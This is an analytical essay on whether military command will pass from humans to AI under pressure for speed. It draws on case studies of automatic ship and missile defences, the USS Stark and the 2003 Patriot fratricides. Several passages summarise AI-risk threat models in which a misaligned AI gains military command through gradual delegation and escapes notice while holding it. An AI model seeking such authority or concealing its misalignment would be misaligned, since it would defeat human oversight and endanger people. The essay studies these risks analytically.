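# Why militaries may keep humans in command despite pressure for speed

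## The claim that speed will remove humans from command, and the institutional reply

Military command is the authority to set aims, commit forces and decide whether to escalate a war. Human officers and political leaders hold it everywhere, although machines do more and more of the work beneath them. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a paper on responsibility for autonomous weapons, notes that armed forces have used software to control weapons for over forty years. Artificial intelligence (AI) now also sorts intelligence, proposes targets and helps to draft plans, work that a commander's staff used to do.

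Many scenarios of AI catastrophe assume that war will force militaries to hand command to machines because humans decide too slowly. Sceptics answer that military institutions have their own reasons to refuse.

The idea that war will become too fast for human commanders is older than today's AI. Thomas K. Adams (2001) presented it in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal. In 2017 John Allen, a retired American general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, named this kind of war "hyperwar". In an extract printed in the magazine Force India, they define it as conflict in which human decision-making is almost absent from the observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop, the cycle the American officer John Boyd used to describe decisions in combat.

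### The speed argument

The argument runs in four steps.

1. Machines decide faster than people do.
2. The faster side wins, because it can act again before the slower side has answered its last move.
3. Rivals copy the faster side, or automate first for fear that the other will.
4. Once both sides fight at machine speed, each human approval is a delay that neither can afford, and humans drop out of the decisions, those of command included.

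An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues from a practitioner's perspective that speed will remove humans from command. Software can cut the time for observing and orienting almost to nothing, but the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. A rival that removes the person will be faster by orders of magnitude. The piece takes its numbers from cyber defence, where an industry tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A human review that did little harm in 2021 can now delay defenders until after the first attack.

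*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the fighting, faster fighting makes AI more necessary, and at some point people can no longer assess the battlefield in time and "must cede decision-making power". American strategists have applied the same reasoning to senior headquarters. According to a 2020 article on the news site Common Dreams, they expected that battles that once took days or weeks could be over in hours or minutes.

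Step one is well supported for narrow tasks. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Step two is weaker. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, has warned that fighting at machine speed can also mean losing a war faster, according to *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a group that works on nuclear risk. Speed also multiplies mistakes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compares the danger with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of value vanished within minutes. Two automated defences could set off a "flash war" in the same way, leaving no time for a human to stop it.

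Step three depends only on a belief about the rival, which may be wrong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the possibility that the companies selling these tools have inflated the threat, and that talk of an AI race is partly rhetoric. Rivals also have some shared interest in keeping humans in command. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that each state might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control, because an enemy's officers are less dangerous than its unsupervised machines.

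Most of the argument's weight rests on step four, which moves from the speed of fighting to the authority over a war.

### Why writers on AI risk care

A misaligned system is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. To threaten humanity, such a system would seem to need to overpower armed forces, which many readers find hard to believe. Under the speed argument, it would not have to fight for control, because war would already have led governments to put it in command.

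Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that AI's power "does not stem from any outright seizure" but from the fact that a force without it would be outmatched. Governments give up authority through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money and looks sensible when made. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect states that rely on humans for defence to fall behind states that give AI more power. They also note that soldiers can refuse orders, and that a government that replaces its soldiers with machines frees itself from that check.

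Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) write in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that a place in military command would give a misaligned system access to sensitive data and internal communications, the power to issue orders, and the freedom to act without case-by-case approval, so signs of its misalignment might go unnoticed for a long time. They call this discussion of misalignment the most speculative part of their work, which covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct war between great powers.

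Fujimoto and Benz are more confident. They write that military leaders "will inevitably conclude" that faster and cheaper AI should replace human operators, an outcome they infer from the incentives of an arms race. The sceptics dispute whether armed forces follow those incentives, and how far up the chain of command.

### Control of a weapon and command of a campaign

Specialists classify human control by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. A human *in the loop* must approve each attack. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* cites the example of Project Maven, an American programme whose software searches drone footage for targets and passes them to people for a decision. A human *on the loop* can stop an attack that the machine has begun, as with the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself. A human *out of the loop* can neither approve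 an attack nor stop it in time.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, observes that if a system finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene, the supervisor never had authority over it. That person is officially on the loop but in practice out of it. Oktenli does not want to slow the machine to human speed because, in his view, that "concedes the tempo advantage". People in the loop can have just as little authority. The Cipher Brief's contributor describes reviewers who cannot check the machine's reasoning at the pace of the operation and end up approving whatever it proposes.

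How much time a human has depends on the decision. If a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile 30 km away, and the missile travels at about 1 km per second, the crew has 30 seconds before it hits. A crew that spends ten seconds identifying the missile and ten more getting permission to fire will shoot when it is 10 km away, and the interceptor still has to reach it. The speed argument is right in this case, and a navy that insists on a careful human decision for every shot will lose ships.

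The next decision might be whether to widen the war by bombing the base the missile came from. Leaders spend hours or days on such a choice. A ten-hour discussion lasts 1,200 times as long as the missile's flight, and a faster missile does not make the discussion more urgent. Kempkey and colleagues count decision timelines of hours among the conditions that kept the Cold War's proxy conflicts from becoming wars between the great powers.

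Controlling a weapon is different from exercising command. A ship's captain can leave each shot to the machine and still decide when to switch it to automatic, while the government decides whether the ship should be in those waters. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes the US Marine Corps' basic doctrine, which holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" and needs judgement that comes from experience and education.

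The boundary between tactical and strategic decisions is not firm. The strategy scholar James Johnson thinks that machines cannot take over strategic decisions, yet he also argues that confining AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its strategic effects. A few hundred automatic exchanges of fire in one morning could draw a government into a wider war that it never chose. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe a slower change, in which AI agents that began as tools for analysis come to direct the people they were meant to inform. A warning of nuclear attack can also leave leaders only minutes to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The difference between controlling a weapon and commanding a campaign therefore does not refute the speed argument, but it does mean that evidence from missile defence cannot settle whether humans will stay in command.

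### The institutional reply

The sceptics' argument starts with the people who would have to give up authority. The sceptics expect institutional restraint, meaning motives, rules and habits inside a military or government that work against delegation. Five of these come up often.

- Commanders are attached to control, since directing forces is what they have trained for and what gives them their standing.
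- They are accountable, and a court or a promotion board that wants to know why civilians died will question an officer and not a program.
- They distrust unreliable systems, because their lives and their missions depend on equipment that works under conditions nobody has tested.
- They fear fratricide, an attack on their own or allied forces by mistake, such as the American Patriot missile batteries committed when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.
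- Political leaders insist on civilian control, because they want to decide for themselves whether a war grows.

This reply predicts that militaries will resist full delegation, in which machines decide what to attack, when to attack and whether to escalate, and no human can review the decision in time. It does not predict that they will resist all automation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American advocacy group ARI, lists several systems that have long been able to engage targets without a person pulling the trigger on each shot, including automatic ship defences and the Patriot missile system. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to fire every shot. Evidence against the sceptics would therefore be a government letting software widen a war with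 no one able to stop it in time, rather than an automatic gun on a destroyer.

Some writers who worry about AI in war partly accept the institutional reply. Kempkey and colleagues list among their main uncertainties that war could make leaders more averse to new and unpredictable systems, since a failure then can be devastating. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, but he thinks their caution in nuclear matters depends on how safe they feel. A state has little reason to gamble on AI unless it doubts that it could strike back after a nuclear attack.

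Civilian leaders sometimes press for speed over caution. In a January memo, the US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo orders faster adoption of AI, including agents for planning campaigns, but does not hand command to them.

### When a commander would delegate

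A simple inequality helps to show which restraints could still matter when a state fears for its existence. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a commander delegates a decision to a machine if

g × V > e × L + q × S

where

- g is the gain in the chance of winning that delegation brings,
- V is the stake, or how much better victory is than defeat,
- e is the chance that the machine makes a serious error,
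- L is the cost of that error,
- q is the chance of personal punishment for the commander, and
- S is the severity of the punishment.

| Case | Gain (g × V) | Cost of error (e × L) | Punishment (q × S) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited war | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 2 against 2.5: the commander keeps control |
| War for survival | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 0.05 × 300 = 15 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 20 against 16: the commander gives it up |
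| War for survival, less reliable machine | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 0.1 × 300 = 30 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 20 against 31: the commander keeps control |

In the limited war, without the fear of punishment, the cost would be 1.5 and the commander would delegate. But the punishment stays the same size as the stakes grow, and once V and L have more than doubled, it is no longer enough to prevent delegation. A restraint can hold at any stakes only if it grows with them, as the cost of error does because L rises with V. On these numbers, any chance of error above about 6.7 per cent keeps the human in control, however high the stakes go.

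Personal punishment may be even weaker than the table suggests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that automation would let military leaders blame their systems for violations of the laws of war, which lowers q. In a war for survival, an officer who kept control and lost might also suffer for that choice.

Much then depends on whether leaders think anything is worse than defeat. The same work describes leaders who face a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they hold back and a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they go ahead. If delegation removed all danger of defeat, g would be 0.99 and e would be 0.1, and leaders would delegate unless they thought losing control was about ten times as bad as losing the war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit risk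 of losing control. But the example assumes an enormous gain. If delegation adds only two percentage points to the chance of winning, and leaders think losing control is as bad as defeat, a 2 per cent chance of losing control is enough to hold them back.

The calculation also depends on what leaders believe about g and e. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users first overrate a new technology and check less carefully for its errors, then later may trust it less than it deserves. Distrust protects human command only while leaders have a fair idea of how often the machine fails, and they could be too confident in it if a war begins during the period of hype.

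Fear of fratricide and fear of unwanted escalation are both fears of the harm an error could do, so they can grow with the war. Attachment to control is harder to classify because it depends on officers' motives. If it is mostly a taste for authority, its weight is fixed and a large enough war will outweigh it. If officers keep control because they believe human judgement wins battles, that belief lowers their estimate of g, so it matters as much in a war for survival as in a small one.

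## Ship and vehicle defences: where militaries already accept automatic fire

For more than forty years, commanders have let machines fire automatically in point defence, the short-range defence of a ship, vehicle or base against incoming weapons. The best-known example is the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy first installed in 1980 on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. If officers are as attached to control as the sceptics say, why did they give it up here, and could the same reasons lead them to give up more?

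### How the machines fire

The Phalanx is a ship's last layer of defence, for use against missiles and aircraft that have got past everything else. The gun carries its own radars. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact file, lists the functions that the gun performs by itself:

1. **Search and detection.** A radar on top of the gun scans the air around the ship and picks up an approaching object.
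2. **Evaluation.** The computer classifies the object as a threat or ignores it. Its targets are anti-ship missiles and fast, low-flying aircraft, so a friendly aircraft that moves like an attacker is at risk.
3. **Tracking.** The radar follows the target while the computer aims the gun.
4. **Engagement.** The gun fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, which would empty its magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 20 seconds.
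5. **Kill assessment.** The computer checks whether the gun has destroyed the target.

In automatic mode, the gun completes all five steps without human approval, though an operator can override it. In manual mode, it stops after the third step and recommends firing, and a sailor in the combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons, has to fire it.

The modes differ by only a few seconds, but that is a large share of the time the crew has to stop a missile. The gun can destroy a missile within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. An Exocet, a French-made anti-ship missile, flies at about 600 miles per hour and covers that mile in six seconds. A sailor who takes three seconds to react uses up half the time the gun has to hit it.

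Aegis is a much larger system that links a warship's radars, computers and long-range missiles. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains that Aegis's automatic mode is for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. He adds that the crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. The US Army's Patriot missile system has a similar mode.

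An Aegis crew makes most of its decisions before an attack. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes modes in which operators set the conditions and the machine then has varying degrees of authority to engage. The crew enters the conditions as if-then rules, which the navy calls doctrine statements. One rule might allow automatic fire at anything that approaches from the enemy's coast below a certain height and above a certain speed, and leave every other contact to an officer. How well the rules work depends on how accurately the crew predicted, perhaps hours earlier, what would fly into the area.

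Tank crews have even less time. Israel's Trophy system uses radar panels on a tank to detect an incoming rocket or missile, calculates whether it will hit, and if so fires a burst of metal pellets to destroy it close to the vehicle. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve a shot. The crew can only decide when to switch the system on and whether to let infantry walk beside the tank while it is on.

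### USS Stark and the cost of holding fire

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit the ship, which never fired its Phalanx defensive gun, and 37 sailors died.

The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile struck, he said (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). On this account, the Stark is a clear case of a commander keeping control of a weapon and his ship being hit as a result.

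The Navy's formal investigation, which the Department of the Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act, found instead that the gun was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had even put it into manual mode. (According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew put it in standby at 9.08 pm, a minute before the first hit.) The sailor who operated it had gone to the toilet at about 8.50 and had not come back. At 9.03 another sailor asked to radio a warning to the fighter, and the officer in charge of the ship's defence told him to wait. At 9.05 the fighter turned towards the ship from about 32 nautical miles away, and nobody in the combat information centre noticed. The pilot fired his first missile at about 9.07. A minute later he fired the second, while the crew was asking him over the radio to identify himself.

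Automatic mode might not have saved the Stark. Its Phalanx gun had an intermittent wiring fault, and the crew had not fired it for practice since March. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the ship also never turned to a position from which the Phalanx could fire. The crew had tracked the fighter for eight minutes, and the crew's orders stated that American forces did not intend "to absorb a first attack". The officers on watch had time to make a decision themselves, but they made none because they expected the aircraft to fly past.

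This is an argument for automation based more on attention than on speed. People on a quiet watch stop expecting an attack, and a 2005 Pentagon plan quoted by Deveraux gave "the better sustained alertness of machines" as a reason to use them for dull missions. But someone has to switch the machine on, and Brindel said he had not done so because he feared hitting the wrong aircraft. That fear is one of the motives the sceptics rely on, and here it applied to the most widely accepted automatic weapon in the fleet.

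### When the gun hits the wrong target

Brindel's fear was reasonable. In 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the battleship USS Missouri while it was shelling their positions in Kuwait. The crew switched the ship's four Phalanxes from standby to automatic, according to TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. The guns did not fire, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down.

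The accident happened later, during a false alarm. Another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar and draws missiles away, and it drifted between the Missouri and the frigate USS Jarrett. The Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, mistook the chaff for a missile, locked on and fired, with nobody in a position to catch the error first. Some of the rounds hit the Missouri. The Navy later described the damage as "superficial", according to TWZ.

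In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice. Both airmen ejected and survived. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the weather was clear and that the ship's crew got the aircraft in their sights instead of the target behind it. This suggests that people chose the wrong target, whichever mode the gun was in, which weakens the accident as evidence against automatic fire.

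Human failures also led to the worst recent American friendly-fire case at sea. In December 2024, while the US Navy was defending Red Sea shipping against missiles and drones from Yemen, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified two F/A-18 fighters from its own carrier group and fired long-range missiles at them. One missile destroyed a fighter, as Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) recounts, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators found that the equipment that tells friend from foe had been failing and nobody had properly dealt with it. They also found that the cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and that planning for that night's flights was confused.

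An automatic mode relying on the same faulty identification equipment could have made the same mistake. Human approval would not reliably have prevented it, because the people had bad information too. Work goes further, arguing that better automation could reduce such errors. He blames overloaded human commanders for the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The damage from these mistakes depended heavily on the weapon's range. A gun with a range of about a mile scratched a battleship, while a long-range missile destroyed a jet that was coming in to land. In the inequality from the previous section, short range keeps L, the harm from an error, low. The gain from delegating is high because the alternative may be losing the ship.

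### The exemption in American policy

American policy makes a special case of this kind of weapon. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts weapons that meet all of these conditions:

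- They are "operator-supervised", which means that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- They select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.
- Their purpose is "local defense".
- They intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", which come too fast or in too great a number for people to handle one by one.
- They protect an installation with people in it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people on board.

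The exemption covers only the senior review, so testing, legal review and the law of war still apply. Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon for other purposes without approval.

Another reason for accepting automation does not appear in the text. A missile in flight will probably hit unless something stops it, so doing nothing is risky, as it was on the Stark, where 37 men died. An officer who is unsure about bombing a suspected headquarters, by contrast, can wait for better information and usually loses little by waiting.

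Two of the conditions hold only loosely. The Phalanx shoots at aircraft, which are equipment but usually have people in them. Supervision is also doubtful when an engagement lasts six seconds. Deveraux thinks people accept defensive automation partly because they believe, perhaps mistakenly, that humans are meaningfully involved. He contrasts the analyst Paul Scharre's image of a centaur, in which a human head directs an animal's body, with the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke's image of a minotaur, in which the machine is the head and directs the human.

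For a single burst of fire, the minotaur, a team in which the machine directs the humans, is the more accurate model. By Burak Oktenli's test, the Phalanx operator has no authority over the first rounds. But the crew of the Jarrett could switch the gun off before it fired at a second cloud of chaff, and could have left it off from the start. Supervisors of these weapons can decide when the machine is on, but they have very little authority over what it does in the next few seconds.

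### A bounded exception or a first step

Some evidence suggests that militaries accept automatic fire in point defence only within firm limits. Crews have treated automatic mode as a brief emergency measure. The Missouri's guns, for example, were in standby until a missile was on its way. The US military has also rejected automation outside these limits. After the Gulf War it developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, to hunt for mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of targets. Work reports that it passed its tests but never entered service, because defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas and longer searches.

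That decision is good evidence of institutional restraint, but money may explain part of the wider pattern. Deveraux argues that hunting weapons of the 1980s and 1990s were too expensive to fire without a known target, and that cheap drones have removed this obstacle. The boundary also had exceptions. In 1979 the Navy began to use CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine, with no further human decision. In the early 1980s it adopted a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for enemy ships by itself, though it never fired one in combat.

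Point defence can also be read as a first step, with its conditions coming to apply to more of the battlefield. Saturation attacks have driven automation from the start. Work traces the US military's early automation of air defence to the mass kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, and later to the fear of atomic bombers.

The exemption has grown. The 2012 directive covered only the static defence of crewed installations and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. The 2023 version also covers networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. It adds a separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which have no crew to save, and that clause does not mention local defence or time-critical attacks. The Department of Defense also allows its deputy secretary to waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need", and a war for survival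 would presumably count as one.

Drones are likely to push automation further. RTX's *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer's description of the Phalanx, describes newer versions that can already engage drones and have a camera that lets operators identify a target by sight before firing. Deveraux imagines a "drone bubble", a swarm of small armed drones that would protect troops by flying into enemy aircraft. A soldier would normally supervise the swarm from a tablet, but if the unit came under attack, the commander could drop the supervision to free the soldier to fight. Deveraux also proposes an "aerial minefield" of drones that could attack supply convoys deep in enemy territory, out of contact with their operators. These drones would not be confined to a small defended area, and their operators could not switch them off. These are one analyst's proposals and not American policy, but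 they show how few steps separate a defensive gun from a weapon that seeks out targets.

Drones also change how long automatic mode stays on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gun in automatic mode fires at a false target once in every 1,000 hours. A ship that uses the mode for ten minutes in each of twenty alarms a year would average one such accident in 300 years. A base that leaves it on day and night would average one about every six weeks. Accidents that frequent would give officers a strong reason to take back control where friendly pilots share the sky, but little stops automation from spreading where the only things in the air are cheap drones, because an error destroys only a drone.

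Some of these conditions therefore protect human control better than others. A military can choose to keep people off the target list, limit the defended area and fit an off switch, but the enemy decides how fast and how densely to attack. As attacks become faster and larger, automatic fire will probably spread to many more weapons, including some that are only loosely defensive.

Accepting automatic fire in ship and vehicle defences does not mean militaries will accept automatic command. A decision to bomb the base that launched a missile allows more time, puts people at risk, has effects far beyond the ship, and cannot be undone by switching something off. The condition most likely to carry over to command is the certainty of loss if nobody acts. No instrument can show that a country will lose a war unless it strikes now, as radar can show that a missile is about to hit a ship. Leaders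 may believe it anyway, and in a war for survival that belief would make the case for automatic fire seem to apply to command too.

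## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles at much longer range than a ship's gun, so its mistakes are more likely to kill. Sceptics of full delegation can cite these accidents as a good reason for armies to distrust automatic weapons. The crews did trust the machine too much, but it is less clear how much control the Army took back afterwards, or whether more human control would have saved the aircraft.

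Patriot has two modes, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The batteries' task in 2003 was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal and destroy the radar.

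### Three incidents

A British Tornado was the first loss. At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, it was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on the radar screen which meant that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists several safeguards that had already failed:

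- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not only those that Iraq might have. They were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. A check before the engines started had found nothing wrong.
- The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, an encrypted signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.
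- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The return route for aircraft did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that these gaps left the battery with only one way to recognise a friendly aircraft, the Mode 4 reply, which failed.

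According to the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different intervals. In a minute, the crew could have asked the neighbouring battery what it saw, whereas ten seconds would have left time for little more than accepting or rejecting the computer's label. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been the wrong choice if the target had been a real missile.

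The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired first, and his anti-radiation missile damaged the radar without hurting anyone, according to Central Command's account in Fox News. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot might have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. StrategyPage is a weaker source than the official inquiries, and it is unclear how the computer classified the F-16. If this account is true, nobody at the battery was in a position to stop the system, so the F-16 pilot had to stop it himself.

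Pilots came to fear their own side's missiles. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, reported that some crews dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and made frantic radio calls to get a Patriot to break its lock.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each engagement. This arrangement was in force on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s flew over central Iraq on their way back to their carrier.

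Central Command found that one battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

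In Hawley's account, by contrast, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false missile track, and the computer had not misread the jet. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. In that mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor, a new type called PAC-3, switched on its own seeker near the target's predicted position, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

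If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot. Commanders had added a human check, and an officer removed it with an order he thought was harmless. If the same interference affected both batteries, the corroborating report also added almost no evidence.

### What the inquiries found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. The board blamed the Mode 4 signal for the shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The signal had performed just as badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that American air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically,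 and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The British inquiry reached similar conclusions about training and isolation, and also found that faulty equipment on the Tornado contributed to the shootdown. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that it had no single cause.

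Hawley asked how the Army had come to rely on the automatic mode. The Army Research Laboratory took up the question after Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, complained that operators had "absolute trust in automation". Hawley begins with what he calls "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate whatever they can without considering the effect on the operators, who are left with the tasks the machine cannot handle. Hardly anyone had worked out what those tasks were for Patriot, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this.

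Patriot's history suggests that military caution may not last. The Army had a sound rule against delegation and abandoned it within twenty years, mainly because the automatic mode had worked well in one war. That mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft do not fly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance told crews not to use it. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for manual engagement, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army was delighted with the result. By 2002, its guidance made automatic engagement the default (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). Hawley had warned against this course in an unpublished 1992 paper, without effect.

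Hawley calculates that American units carried out 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 and that two of them hit friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent, which Hawley calls unacceptable. But with so few engagements, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, so the rate from this one short war cannot be used to predict the rate in the next. It also leaves out the thousands of friendly aircraft that Patriot units did not fire at.

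### Why a very accurate system still raised false alarms

A base rate is how common something is among all the cases that a system examines. When real missiles are rare, even an accurate classifier will produce many false alarms for each true one. The Defense Science Board's numbers allow a rough calculation. In 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or individual flights. Suppose that the system recognises every real missile and misreads one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. This error rate is an assumption and not a measurement. Then

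false alarms = 41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1

false share of all alarms = 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) = 31 per cent

A computer that correctly identifies 99.99 per cent of friendly flights would therefore be wrong in nearly a third of its alarms. That fraction depends heavily on the assumed error rate and the number of missiles.

| Assumed error rate | Real missiles | Friendly aircraft flagged | False share of alarms |
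|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 9 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 sorties | 9 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 9 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 sorties | 900 | 4.1 | 0.5% |

Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But the sortie is a crude measure, because an aircraft could pass several of the 60 or so batteries on a single flight. The board estimated that Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, one fatal error per million would account for both losses. No realistic amount of testing would reveal an error rate that low, so officers could never get proof that the system was safe.

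An alarm was much weaker evidence of an attack than the crew's training suggested. They had practised responding to attacks, so nearly every alarm in the simulator was real, and the British inquiry noted that they had not learned to spot false ones.

The last row of the table is closer to the heavy attack for which Patriot's automatic methods made sense. With 900 missiles in the sky, almost every alarm is real, and an operator who pauses over each one will let missiles through. The expected number of friendly aircraft flagged does not change, but the harm from those errors is now small beside the damage that 900 missiles could do. So distrust that was justified in 2003 might be a mistake in a war for survival. But a heavy attack could also raise the error rate, since it would bring more interference, damaged equipment and aircraft returning without working IFF. It is unclear how far these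 effects would offset the higher base rate.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. People may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or act wrongly because it gave a false one. Kahn and colleagues use Patriot as their example of acting on a false alert. General Vane asked how to keep an operator vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

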